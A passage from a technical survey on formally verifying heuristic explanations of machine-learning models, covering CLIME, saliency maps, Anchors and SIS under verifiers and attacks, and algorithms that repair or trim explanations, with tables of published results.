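2. Otherwise, start with all the rules and try removing each in turn. Leave a rule out if the explanation is still sufficient without it.
3. Report the rules that remain.

A person then has to judge only those rules. This is easier for some datasets than for others, because it is hard to tell whether a rule with six conditions describes a real regularity or a coincidence in the data. On *compas*, about 98% of the rules that contributed to explanations had at most four conditions, whereas on *recidivism* more than a quarter had over five.

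The instance being explained must also satisfy the rules. If a false rule excludes it, an explanation containing all the features in that rule matches no allowed input, so no counterexample can exist and the explanation passes the check automatically. Cooper and Amgoud prevent this by defining explanations only for instances that satisfy the rules.

### Putting the rules into the heuristic

Rules can also guide the search for an explanation. LIME switches components off independently, so it may fit its linear model to many impossible inputs. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLIME, which lets the user supply a logical formula and samples only inputs that satisfy it. CLIME draws each permitted input with equal or nearly equal probability, then fits a linear model. Like LIME, it only needs to query the model being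 explained.

Shrotri and colleagues tested it on bank data used to predict whether a client will open a term deposit. Some of the hand-written constraints, which they took from earlier work by Deutch and Frost, are true by definition. For example, if the bank has never contacted a client, the time since the last contact must be undefined. Others are doubtful. One requires students to be unmarried and under 35, which excludes real people such as married students.

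CLIME measures an explanation by its fidelity, the share of permitted inputs on which the linear model and the original model give the same label. It estimates this value ρ by sampling, with a guarantee that the estimate ρ̂ satisfies

P((1 − ε)ρ ≤ ρ̂ ≤ (1 + ε)ρ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses the tolerance ε and the error probability δ. If the fidelity is below a threshold, CLIME can stop early and report only that it is low. On 150 formulas from the counting study of Anchors' rules, this method was on average 7.5 times as fast as the approximate counter, with the same guarantee.

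On the bank data, the constraints hardly changed the average fidelity, which was 0.90 without them and 0.89 with them. It rose to 0.98 when Shrotri and colleagues also restricted the explanation to clients whom the bank had never contacted. Three features about earlier contact have fixed values for these clients, so they cannot account for differences between them. All three were among the five features that appeared most often in the explanations without constraints, but none of them appeared once the constraints were added. On *adult*, the fidelity for men without a college degree was only 0.68, and it rose to 0.98 when the group was further restricted to those with no recorded capital gains or losses.

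Both increases came from explaining the model for a narrower group. High fidelity also doesn't imply sufficiency, so a solver would still have to check the highest-weighted features against the same constraints.

CLIME can also expose models that exploit LIME's unrealistic samples. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how to build a classifier that decides by race when an input resembles the data and by an unrelated feature when it doesn't. Most of LIME's samples don't resemble the data, so on a recidivism dataset LIME ranked the unrelated feature first for all 200 instances. Shrotri and colleagues limited the number of features in which CLIME's samples could differ from the instance's three nearest neighbours. Race came first in 60% of explanations when the limit was two, but the unrelated feature came first almost every time when it was five or more.

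A solver with access to the classifier should refute the unrelated feature as an explanation under any of the three choices of allowed inputs. It only needs to find a realistic person with the same value for that feature, a different race and a different prediction.

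## Saliency maps and Anchors on image and text networks

Because photographs have no written rules to exclude impossible ones, tests on images usually limit the counterexamples by distance. Each pixel outside the explanation may move only so far from its original value, and this limit is the perturbation radius, ε. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation at radius ε if

f(z) = f(x) for every z that has the same values as x on S and satisfies |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i outside S.

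This is the usual definition of sufficiency, with a neighbourhood of x as the set of allowed inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and also allows other measures of distance. If black is 0 and white is 1, a radius of 0.01 lets every free pixel independently get lighter or darker by up to one hundredth of the range.

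### Why a radius replaces the whole-space test

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) present a tool that uses a verifier to build sufficient explanations for image networks. They argue that allowing every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic.

One example is a handwritten "2" from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. An explanation of its label needs some of the black background as well as the white strokes most people would point to, because the digit could become a "0" or a "3" if black pixels along the left side or in the middle turned white.

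A small radius prevents changes large enough to redraw the digit, without needing rules or a second model to recognise realistic images. But the guarantee then covers only small changes, so an explanation that passes at radius 0.01 may fail when the same traffic sign appears against a different background.

Whether an explanation suffices also depends on the radius. An explanation that suffices at one radius suffices at every smaller one. Wu and colleagues show that, for an image of a "0", more pixels can vary freely as the radius shrinks from 100% of the pixel range to 5%. At 1%, all of them can, so the empty set is a sufficient explanation, and so is every other set of pixels.

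A pass at a small radius may therefore reflect a robust network rather than a good explanation. A failure means that slight changes to only the pixels outside the explanation can flip the network's label, producing an adversarial example.

### Why a gradient can miss a feature

Suppose a model labels an input positive when the score

s = x₁ − 3·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.2

is above zero, where ReLU(a) equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 0), the score is 0.8. Its slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, because the ReLU is flat there. A saliency map gives x₂ a value of zero, and cutting the map to its top feature leaves x₁ alone.

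With x₁ fixed at 1, the score stays at 0.8 until x₂ reaches 0.5. It then falls by 3 per unit of x₂ and reaches zero at x₂ = 0.5 + 0.8/3 ≈ 0.77. So x₁ alone is sufficient at radius 0.5 but not at 0.8, where x₂ = 0.8 gives a score of −0.1. The table shows the lowest score that the free features can produce at four radii.

| Radius | x₁ fixed | x₂ fixed | Neither fixed | Minimal sufficient explanations |
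|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | the empty set |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | x₁ alone; x₂ alone |
| 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.82 | x₂ alone |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | x₁ and x₂ together |

At radius 0.5, x₁ is sufficient but redundant, because no feature needs to be fixed. At radius 0.78, the only minimal explanation is x₂, the feature with zero saliency.

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) add in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that noise makes the gradients of large vision models even less reliable.

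A saliency map can also fail when the gradient is accurate everywhere. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, freeing feature i can lower the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, so the lowest possible score is

s(x) − ε · Σ|wᵢ|, summed over the features outside S.

For any given number of features, keeping those with the largest |wᵢ| makes the loss as small as possible. If every feature can move by ε in both directions, the saliency ranking is therefore the best one available. (This was not true over the whole feature space, where the model with weights 5, 2 and 2 did not need its most heavily weighted feature.)

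But the cut-off can still be wrong. For example, an explanation might keep the 39 most salient pixels, about 5%, of a 784-pixel image with a score of 0.5. If each of the other 745 pixels has a weight of 0.01, changing one of them within a radius of 0.1 can lower the score by only 0.001. Changing all of them can lower it by 0.745, which flips the label.

Sampling can go wrong in a similar way. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that compute a separate number from each feature and add them up. People usually interpret these networks by plotting each feature's contribution at sampled points. In one of the paper's illustrations, the samples suggest that fixing feature 1 guarantees a positive output, but they miss a dip in feature 2's contribution deep enough to flip the label.

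### Cutting a map to its top pixels

To turn a map into a definite set of pixels, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, sort the features by their scores and keep the top K. The user can choose K, but Hsieh and colleagues prefer to repeat the test for many values of K. For each set S they look for the smallest change to the other features that flips the label:

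ε*(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ is zero on S.

S is sufficient at every radius below ε*(S). In the two-feature example, ε* is about 0.77 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. When ε* is plotted against K, a larger area under the curve means a better ranking. Using the area avoids judging a map at a single arbitrary cut-off and radius.

Computing ε* exactly is intractable for modern networks, so researchers estimate it with an upper or lower bound. An attack searches for a counterexample, and the size of the change that produces one is an upper bound on ε*. A verifier proves that no counterexample exists within some distance, and that distance is a lower bound. Hsieh and colleagues chose an attack because verifiers were too slow and often gave much looser bounds.

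Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the free pixels in the direction that most damages the original prediction, and pulls them back whenever they leave the neighbourhood. Fel and colleagues warn that it can miss counterexamples. In the two-feature model with x₁ fixed, for example, the slope at (1, 0) is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves x₂. An attack can therefore prove that an explanation is incorrect, but not that it is sufficient.

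Fel and colleagues use verified bounds instead. As in the toy network with three inputs, a fixed set of pixels is sufficient if the range of scores for the original class lies above the range for every other class. If the ranges overlap, the set may still be sufficient, because the original class's lowest score and another class's highest score may occur on different images.

Few studies use a verifier to test plain gradient maps. *VeriX* and the newer tool ViTaX use sensitivity measures to decide which pixels the verifier should handle first, not as explanations to check, so there is no figure for gradient saliency comparable to the verifier's results for Anchors and SIS. The nearest evidence comes from an attack on a related method.

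### An attack on gradient-based masks

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) tested Anchors, SIS and a method they call gradient search. Fong and Vedaldi introduced this method in 2017. It learns a mask over the image by gradient descent, using many gradients in succession, whereas a saliency map uses one.

They ran these methods on a small network for MNIST, on ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and on ResNet50 for ImageNet (larger photographs of many kinds of object). They then fixed the pixels in each explanation and attacked the rest with PGD at radius 0.12. An explanation passed if the attack did not change the label.

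| Dataset | Method | Pixels kept (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anchors | 9.0 | 97.5 |
| | SIS | 2.4 | 98.1 |
| | Gradient search | 40.4 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anchors | 20.9 | 86.5 |
| | SIS | 0.9 | 84.6 |
| | Gradient search | 60.7 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 20.3 | 88.9 |
| | SIS | 0.15 | 77.3 |
| | Gradient search | 79.0 | 90.9 |

Every failure is a counterexample to sufficiency. On ImageNet, gradient search kept 79% of the pixels, but the attack still flipped the label for about 9% of the images by changing the other 21%.

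The passes are much weaker evidence. SIS kept 0.15% of the pixels on ImageNet and passed on 77% of the images. If those explanations were sufficient, the label would stay the same under every change of up to 0.12 per pixel to almost the entire image, but far smaller changes are usually enough to change the label in networks with standard training. The attack described in the appendix also took only ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, in a neighbourhood up to 0.24 wide.

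Another result on MNIST supports this. Filling the free pixels with random values changed the label for 8.9% of the Anchors explanations, while the attack changed it for only 2.5%. According to the appendix, both tests stayed within a bounded neighbourhood. If the radius was the same, random changes found more counterexamples than an attack designed to find them.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur also turned every pixel outside the explanation black. On MNIST, this changed the label for 83.9% of the Anchors explanations, 53.9% of those from SIS and 83.3% of those from gradient search. The blackened images mostly lie outside the radius, so they don't contradict the attack results. But a single image that changes the label is enough to show that an explanation isn't sufficient over the whole feature space, so most of the gradient-search masks fail that stricter test.

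### Anchors and SIS under a verifier

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues checked explanations from Anchors and SIS with CORA, a neural network verifier. They used 100 images from each of three datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table shows the share of explanations that were sufficient.

| Dataset | Radius | Anchors | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 25% | 22% |
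| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 17% | 6% |

With 100 images, a result of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 34%. The sample is too small to show a difference between Anchors and SIS on MNIST or CIFAR-10, though the gap on GTSRB is probably real. SIS was also slow, taking 323 seconds per MNIST image, while the fastest verified method in the study found a minimal sufficient explanation in 122 seconds.

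The percentages are low partly because of the networks tested, which are small by current standards. The MNIST network is a stack of fully connected layers with 200 units each, and the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks have two convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. Bassan and colleagues chose the smaller radius for CIFAR-10 because that network was not very robust. The same sets of pixels would pass more often on a more robust network, and all of them would pass at a small enough radius.

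The radius for CIFAR-10 is only 0.001. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per colour, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network uses that scale, no other ordinary image file lies within the radius, so the counterexamples are inputs that the network can process but that can't be saved as ordinary image files. They still refute a claim about every input in the neighbourhood, but they matter less to someone who wants to know how the network treats real photographs.

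A slightly different radius would have changed the results. On MNIST, the verified explanations averaged 59 of 784 pixels at radius 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. A method that always returned 100 pixels would look much better at 0.007 than at 0.012.

The study lacks a baseline for interpreting Anchors' 25% pass rate. For some images, the empty set may already be sufficient at the chosen radius, in which case any output from Anchors passes. The share of such images, or the pass rate of random sets of the same size, would show how much of the 25% is due to the features Anchors selects.

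The verifier may also have missed some sufficient explanations. CORA's bounds can be looser than the true range, so it can fail to prove that a valid explanation is valid. *FAME* (2026) calls such a verifier incomplete. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) allows for this by defining explanations in terms of what a particular verifier can prove. Bassan and colleagues do not report how many of the failures came with a counterexample, so 25% is best read as the share that CORA could prove sufficient, and the true share may be higher.

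On MNIST, 97.5% of the Anchors explanations passed the attack at radius 0.12, but only 25% passed the verifier at radius 0.01, even though a smaller radius is an easier test. The limits of the two methods help explain this discrepancy. An attack can miss counterexamples and so pass too many explanations, while an incomplete verifier can pass too few. The two studies also used different networks, so the true rate for either one need not lie between the two figures.

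They probably also ran Anchors differently. For images, Anchors chooses among patches, so its result depends on how the user divides the image. Its explanations covered 9% of an MNIST image on average in tests by Bassan, Eliav and Gur, but 63% in tests by Wu and colleagues. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* does not report the patches or the perturbation distribution used for its Anchors results.

The failures can also occur when precision is high, because Anchors replaces whole patches and doesn't search for the worst combination of tiny changes. A rule can hold on 99% of replaced backgrounds and still fail when hundreds of free pixels each shift by 0.01 in the wrong direction.

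Bassan and colleagues also compared the explanations for GTSRB with human annotations of where the sign is. In their verified explanations, 93% of the pixels lay on the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This overlap does not measure sufficiency, but the lower figure for Anchors fits Wu and colleagues' finding that strong light behind a sign can distort the patches, so that an anchor extends into the background.

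### Replacing the background

A radius of 0.01 does not cover the changes that Anchors was designed for. Wu and colleagues tested those changes directly by generating 100 anchors for each of two datasets and laying each anchor's pixels over other images from the same dataset. An anchor passed if the label never changed.

| Number of other images | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST anchors that survived | 85 | 52 | 40 | 37 |
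| GTSRB anchors that survived | 72 | 23 | 16 | 15 |

Over the whole feature space, at least 63 of the 100 MNIST anchors and 85 of the 100 GTSRB anchors are incorrect. With one of the incorrect anchors, for a "keep right" sign, changing the background made the network predict "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The anchors covered more than half of the image on average in both datasets.

Testing an anchor on a small sample of backgrounds is misleading. An anchor that holds on 95% of backgrounds has a 60% chance of holding on all of ten sampled backgrounds, but less than a 1% chance of holding on all of 100. Most of the 52 MNIST anchors that held on 100 backgrounds therefore probably hold on well over 95%, yet 15 of them failed on at least one of the first 1,000. Many of the refuted anchors may meet their formal threshold.

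Wu and colleagues list their own explanations as 100% robust in the same comparison, but that guarantee covers changes of up to 5% of the pixel range on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB, not new backgrounds. The comparison therefore evaluates their method on small changes and the other method on large ones. They left LIME out because robustness is not its main goal.

In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) adapted both LIME and Anchors to look for a small set of features that keeps the label with high probability. They explained 100 correctly labelled images from each dataset. They then filled the rest of each image with pixels from a chosen target class, such as a 60 km/h sign for a picture of a stop sign, and repeated this 500 times.

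On MNIST, the network predicted a class other than the target in 93% of trials for LIME and 94% for Anchors. On GTSRB, the figures were 60% for LIME and 56% for Anchors. VeriX's explanations reached 99% on MNIST and 93% on GTSRB, but they were much larger, with 472 features on MNIST compared with 44 for LIME and 42 for Anchors. A change to a third class counted as a success, so these figures overstate how often the network kept the original label.

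ViTaX, the tool that Wang and colleagues propose, scored 97% on MNIST and 70% on GTSRB, even though a verifier had approved its explanations. ViTaX selects features that are sensitive to the target class and proves that small changes to those features cannot make the target class score as high as the original class. It does not prove that the label holds when the other features change, so a "verified" explanation is not necessarily sufficient.

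### Text

A language network first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that, unlike the word itself, can change by a small amount such as 0.01. Wu and colleagues describe two versions of the radius that La Malfa and colleagues introduced in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) for networks that classify the sentiment of a text. In one, the embedding of every word outside the explanation may change by up to ε. In the other, the neighbourhood comes from the k words whose embeddings are closest to the original. The first version is closer to the test for images, but most of the points it allows do not correspond to any word, so a counterexample may not correspond to any actual text.

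Bassan and colleagues also ran their verifier on a small medical-text classifier by perturbing the input's embedding. The sufficient explanations averaged 6.67 features and took less than a second to find. This experiment compared two verifier-based methods and did not include Anchors.

The evidence for larger language networks comes from replacing words. Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested BERT, a widely used language network, on two tasks. The IMDB task is classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and the SNLI task is classifying whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept the words in each explanation and replaced all the others with either random words or BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. The table shows how often the label stayed the same.

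| Method | IMDB, random words | IMDB, all masked | SNLI, random words | SNLI, all masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 89.1% | 39.6% | 35.2% | 40.2% |
| Anchors with similar words | 89.1% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 33.9% |
| SIS | 89.0% | 97.9% | 44.8% | 49.3% |

On IMDB, Anchors kept about 1% of the text. That was usually enough to preserve the prediction when the other words were replaced with random ones, but not when they were masked. Anchors' usual sampling almost never tests a fully masked text. If it hides each word half the time, it hides all of a given 20 words only about once in a million samples. SIS does well under masking because its search imposes nearly the same condition.

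On SNLI, the label stayed the same for only 35% of the Anchors explanations when the words outside the explanation were replaced at random. With three possible labels, that is close to the rate expected by chance if the words in the explanation had no influence.

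## Repairing and trimming heuristic explanations with a verifier

A counterexample shows that an explanation is incorrect, but not how to correct it. Fixing the explanation by hand can take many attempts. If a user adds "has a tail" to Anchors' rule for the pit viper because the toad has none, the solver can return another counterexample, a sparrow, which has a tail but is labeled "bird". Ignatiev and colleagues therefore had XPlainer repair incorrect explanations automatically. It also removes unneeded features from sufficient ones.

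### The repair algorithm

The algorithm takes the model, the instance, its prediction and the incorrect explanation:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the instance.
2. Go through the features outside the heuristic explanation. Free each one and ask the solver whether the prediction can now change. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
3. Do the same with the features inside the heuristic explanation.
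4. Return the features that are still fixed.

This is the deletion procedure for finding a minimal explanation, with the features in the heuristic explanation tested last to give them the best chance of staying.

The result is sufficient because the algorithm starts from the full instance, which is sufficient, and frees a feature only after the solver proves that the remaining ones still force the prediction. It is also minimal, in whatever order the algorithm tests the features. The algorithm keeps a feature only when the solver finds a counterexample without it. That counterexample agrees with the instance on every other feature in the final explanation, so the explanation would not be sufficient without that feature.

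This argument does not depend on the quality of the heuristic explanation, so the algorithm would also turn a random set of features into a correct explanation.

The result is not always the correct explanation closest to the original, meaning the one with the fewest features added or removed. Suppose the model approves a loan if the applicant owns a house or has both a job and savings, and a heuristic method returns only "job" for an applicant with all three. The closest correct explanation is "job and savings", which adds one feature. But if the algorithm tests "savings" first, it frees that feature, because the house and job still guarantee approval. It then keeps "house", since a job alone is not enough, and frees "job", since the house is enough. The output is "house", which is correct and minimal but shares no features with the original.

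Finding the closest correct explanation is harder because there can be exponentially many candidates to rule out. If the heuristic explanation is empty, every feature in the answer counts as a change, so the closest correct explanation is also the smallest one. Finding the smallest one is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks. Ignatiev and colleagues point to similar results for related problems and accept an approximate solution, which needs only one NP query per feature.

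### What remains of the pit viper's rule

Anchors' rule for the viper was "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins". Of the 13 features outside the rule, eight appear in no tree of the Zoo model, so the algorithm frees them immediately. It tests the other five in the order of the dataset:

- Freeing "no feathers" lets the bird score rise to 0.2853, so the feature stays.
- Freeing "backbone" lets the invertebrate score rise to 0.1088, so it stays.
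- Freeing "venomous" lowers the reptile score to −0.0445 at worst, which is still the highest score, so it goes.
- Freeing "no legs" lets the bug score rise to 0.1842, so it stays.
- Freeing "tail" allows an animal with neither tail nor venom, which the model labels an amphibian, so it stays.

The algorithm then trims the rule itself, dropping hair and teeth because the model ignores them. It keeps milk and fins because freeing them would let mammal or fish get the highest score. The repaired explanation is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail", which keeps two of the rule's four conditions and adds four new ones. These are the same six features that XPlainer gave earlier.

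"Repair" overstates what the procedure does here, because Anchors' rule did not affect the result. "Milk" and "fins" belong to every sufficient explanation of the viper's label, so the procedure would have kept them whatever Anchors returned. Testing all 17 features in dataset order, with no heuristic explanation, gives the same six features. The original explanation can influence the outcome only when the prediction has several minimal explanations. The viper's label has two, but they differ only in "tail" and "venomous", and Anchors' rule includes neither.

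Much of a typical repaired explanation seems to be new. The average size grew from 2.2 features to 9.0 on *german* and from 2.8 to 4.2 on *adult*, so at least three quarters of the features on *german* and a third of those on *adult* did not come from Anchors. When XPlainer computes a smallest explanation instead of a minimal one, it ignores the incorrect explanation and starts from scratch, although Ignatiev and colleagues still list this under "repair".

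Repair gives the user a reason for each condition, which the original explanation lacked. Every feature that stays fixed has a counterexample showing that the prediction can change without it, such as the tailless, non-venomous amphibian for "tail". VeriX, by Wu and colleagues, returns these counterexamples with the explanation, since its search already produces them.

### What repair costs

The table gives average times in seconds for the boosted trees in the XPlainer study. "Check" is the single query that tests whether an explanation is sufficient. The last four rows give the time to repair an incorrect explanation or trim a sufficient one, first to a minimal explanation and then to a smallest one.

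| Step | adult | lending | recidivism | compas | german |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Anchors | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Check | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 1.33 |
| Repair, minimal | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 8.26 |
| Trim, minimal | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.89 |
| Repair, smallest | 1.58 | 0.37 | 1.18 | 0.23 | 63.02 |
| Trim, smallest | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 7.14 |

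On every dataset except *german*, repairing an explanation to a minimal one took less time than generating an explanation with LIME. For models of this size, speed is therefore a weak reason to leave an incorrect explanation unrepaired. Repair took more than eight seconds on *german*, which has the most features and needs the longest explanations.

Finding the smallest explanation is not worth the extra time on some datasets. On *adult*, it took almost four times as long and shortened the average explanation by only 0.3 features. On *german*, it took more than seven times as long but removed almost three features.

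### Trimming a sufficient explanation

If a heuristic explanation passes the check, XPlainer can refine it by running the deletion procedure on its features and leaving all others free. Suppose a heuristic method gives "hair, milk and a backbone" as the explanation for why the Zoo model classifies a bear as a mammal. This explanation is sufficient because the model classifies every animal that gives milk as a mammal. Three queries remove hair and the backbone and leave "milk". Starting from the full instance would require testing every feature the model uses.

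Trimming saves time by making one query for each feature in the explanation instead of one for each feature in the data. Individual queries can be harder, because more features are free from the start. In the table, trimming was faster than repair in nine of ten comparisons. Some of these averages are based on few cases. For example, only three of Anchors' 1,000 rules for *german* were sufficient.

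Unlike repair, refinement adds no features, so every feature in the result comes from the heuristic method. This also limits how short the result can be. If the heuristic explanation of the loan approval is "job and savings", refinement can remove neither feature and will never find the shorter explanation "house". Even the version that takes more computation finds only the smallest sufficient explanation within the original set.

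Bassan and colleagues apply the same idea without a heuristic explanation in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. They merge similar neurons into a much smaller network whose output ranges enclose the original's outputs. Any set of features that suffices for the small network then provably suffices for the original, although it may include unneeded features. They trim such a set on progressively larger versions of the network until it is minimal for the original. They remove most features while the network is still small and each query is fast.

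### Using the heuristic only to choose the order

Repair uses a heuristic explanation to sort features into two groups, but the deletion procedure can also follow a complete ranking. The verifier still decides whether each feature can be removed, so the final explanation is correct for any order. A bad ranking can make the explanation longer or the search slower.

A small example shows why the least important features should be freed first. Suppose a model predicts "yes" when its score is at least 0, and an instance scores 1.0. Four features contribute to the score independently, and freeing them can lower it by at most 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If the procedure starts with the smallest, it can free the last two features, which lowers the score by at most 0.5. Freeing a third could lower the score by at least 1.1 in total, so the explanation keeps two features. If the procedure starts with the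 largest, freeing the first feature could lower the score by 0.9, and no other feature can then be freed. Both explanations are minimal, but the second has three features.

This ordering is guaranteed to work for neural additive models, which compute a number from each feature separately and add up the results. Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to bound how far each feature can lower the score, tightening the bounds until it is clear which feature in each pair matters more. They prove that replacing a feature in a sufficient explanation with a more important one leaves the explanation sufficient, so the most important features, up to the right cut-off, form a smallest explanation. A binary search finds the cut-off with a number of queries that grows logarithmically with the number of features.

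In most networks the features interact, so no fixed ranking has this guarantee. VeriX estimates a pixel's importance by changing it and measuring how much the network's confidence in the original label falls. It sets the pixel to zero for traffic signs, but reverses its brightness for MNIST digits, whose background pixels are already zero. The verifier then tests pixels from least to most sensitive.

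Wu and colleagues compared the sensitivity order with a random order. On MNIST, the sensitivity order reduced the average explanation from 294.2 pixels to 180.6 (39%), while the average time rose from 157 to 175 seconds. On GTSRB, it reduced the average only from 383.5 pixels to 357.0 (7%). They also tried 100 random orders on each of ten MNIST images, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation. Its benefit varies between networks and datasets, but it adds little to the running time.

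This ranking measures the effect of large changes to a pixel, but the explanation has to hold only for changes within the perturbation radius. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) present an alternative, VeriX+, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. VeriX+ lets one pixel at a time vary within the radius and calculates a lower bound on the original class's score. It ranks pixels with the highest bounds first, because letting them vary reduces the guaranteed score the least.

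VeriX+ also saves time by testing pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that half of the pixels can all vary at once, a single query replaces hundreds. If not, VeriX+ splits the batch and tries again. This gives the same explanation as testing the pixels individually in the same order, but it takes about 50% more queries when every pixel belongs to the explanation. Each check also starts with the most likely rival class, where a counterexample is most likely to turn up. QuickXplain, another search method, tends to give smaller explanations than the batch method but takes longer. Wu and colleagues report reductions of up to 38% in explanation size on GTSRB and up to 90% in time on MNIST.

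*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* bases the order on a quantity its verifier has to bound anyway, the smallest gap between the original class's score and that of any other class. The original class's score can fall without changing the label if the other classes' scores fall too.

*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) ranks pixels by their LIME weights and uses a verifier to test which can be dropped from the explanation, starting with the least important. If the ranking were perfect, the removable pixels would all come before the necessary ones, and a single binary search would find the boundary. LIME's ranking is imperfect, so the method runs several binary searches, each of which finds one more pixel to keep.

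They also speed up the search by reusing counterexamples. They hold the pixels already freed at the values those pixels take in a counterexample, then let one other pixel vary. If the label can still flip, that pixel has to stay in the explanation. Such a query is fast because only one pixel changes, and in their tests this technique did the most to determine which pixels belong in the explanation.

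A parallel search estimates how far the result is from the smallest explanation. A feature that can flip the label by itself must be in every sufficient explanation, and if two features can flip it together, at least one of them must be. The number of single features plus the fewest needed to include at least one feature from every pair is a lower bound on the size of any explanation. For the pit viper, five features can flip the label alone, and "tail" and "venomous" can do so together. The lower bound is 5 + 1 = 6, so an explanation with six features is as small as possible.

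Bassan and Katz tested the method on small networks for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using the 100 images on which each network was least confident. After an hour, the average explanation was at most 1.61 times the size of the lower bound on MNIST and 1.19 times on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, their method settled the status of 40.4% more pixels than the plain deletion procedure and gave explanations 9.7% smaller at the time limit. Both methods used LIME's ranking, so these gains come from the search and do not show whether LIME ranks pixels better than a random order would.

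### Keeping every original word

XPlainer's repair may discard parts of the heuristic explanation. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, describe a repair for text that keeps all of it. If F is the set of words in the heuristic explanation, they look for the smallest set E such that

F ⊆ E, and E is sufficient.

A solution always exists because the whole text is sufficient. The user can also give each word a penalty, and the method then minimises the total penalty instead of the number of words.

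This is closer to what most people would call a repair, since the result contains the original explanation and as few extra words as possible. But it also preserves the original's mistakes. For the pit viper, it would keep hair and teeth and add four features, giving eight conditions, two of which have no effect. The result is sufficient but may be redundant, whereas XPlainer's is always minimal.

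Their tests on short film reviews and tweets showed the need for repair. Each word outside the explanation could move within a box in embedding space that contains its 15 or 25 nearest words. Anchors' rules had an average precision of at least 97% for every combination of dataset and network, but at most 12.5% of them were sufficient, and none were for convolutional networks on film reviews. Here too, some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any actual text.

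Finding the smallest extension is the problem of finding a smallest explanation with an extra condition, so it has the same high worst-case complexity. Like the earlier algorithm for smallest explanations, the method collects counterexamples, and those that change only a few words narrow the search most. La Malfa and colleagues therefore run an attack to try to find such counterexamples before calling the verifier. For one two-word review, this cut the time to find a smallest explanation from 88 seconds to 9. For another short review, the search took 79 seconds with the attack and had not finished after two hours without it.

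### Training a network to output an explanation

Another approach is to change the network. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train networks that output a number between 0 and 1 for every feature along with the prediction. Features with a value of at least 0.5 form the explanation. Training minimises

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card.

L_pred is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The training procedure calculates L_faith by keeping the features in the explanation, changing the others, and running the network again. This penalty is high if the prediction changes. L_card is the sum of the values assigned to the features, which discourages long explanations. Without it, the network could avoid the L_faith penalty by including every feature. The weights λ and ξ balance the three terms.

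The method can replace the other features with a fixed value, random values, or the result of an attack that tries to flip the prediction. The table shows image results under the attack at radius 0.12 from the earlier comparison of Anchors and SIS. Bassan, Eliav and Gur also used this attack in training.

| Dataset | Pixels kept (%) | Passed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 | 99.3 | +0.15 |
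| CIFAR-10 | 13.0 | 90.4 | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 80.9 | −4.7 |

Each explanation takes a tiny fraction of a second once training is complete, whereas Anchors averaged about two minutes per image on ImageNet. Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual.

This does not prove that the explanations are sufficient. The attack refuted about 19% of them on ImageNet, and it can miss counterexamples to the rest. A verifier would still need to check any explanation the attack did not refute, and the refuted ones would still need repair.

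The comparison with Anchors and SIS also favours the new method because those methods explained networks with ordinary training, while the new method's networks were trained against the same kind of attack later used to test them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more robust networks rather than a better choice of pixels.

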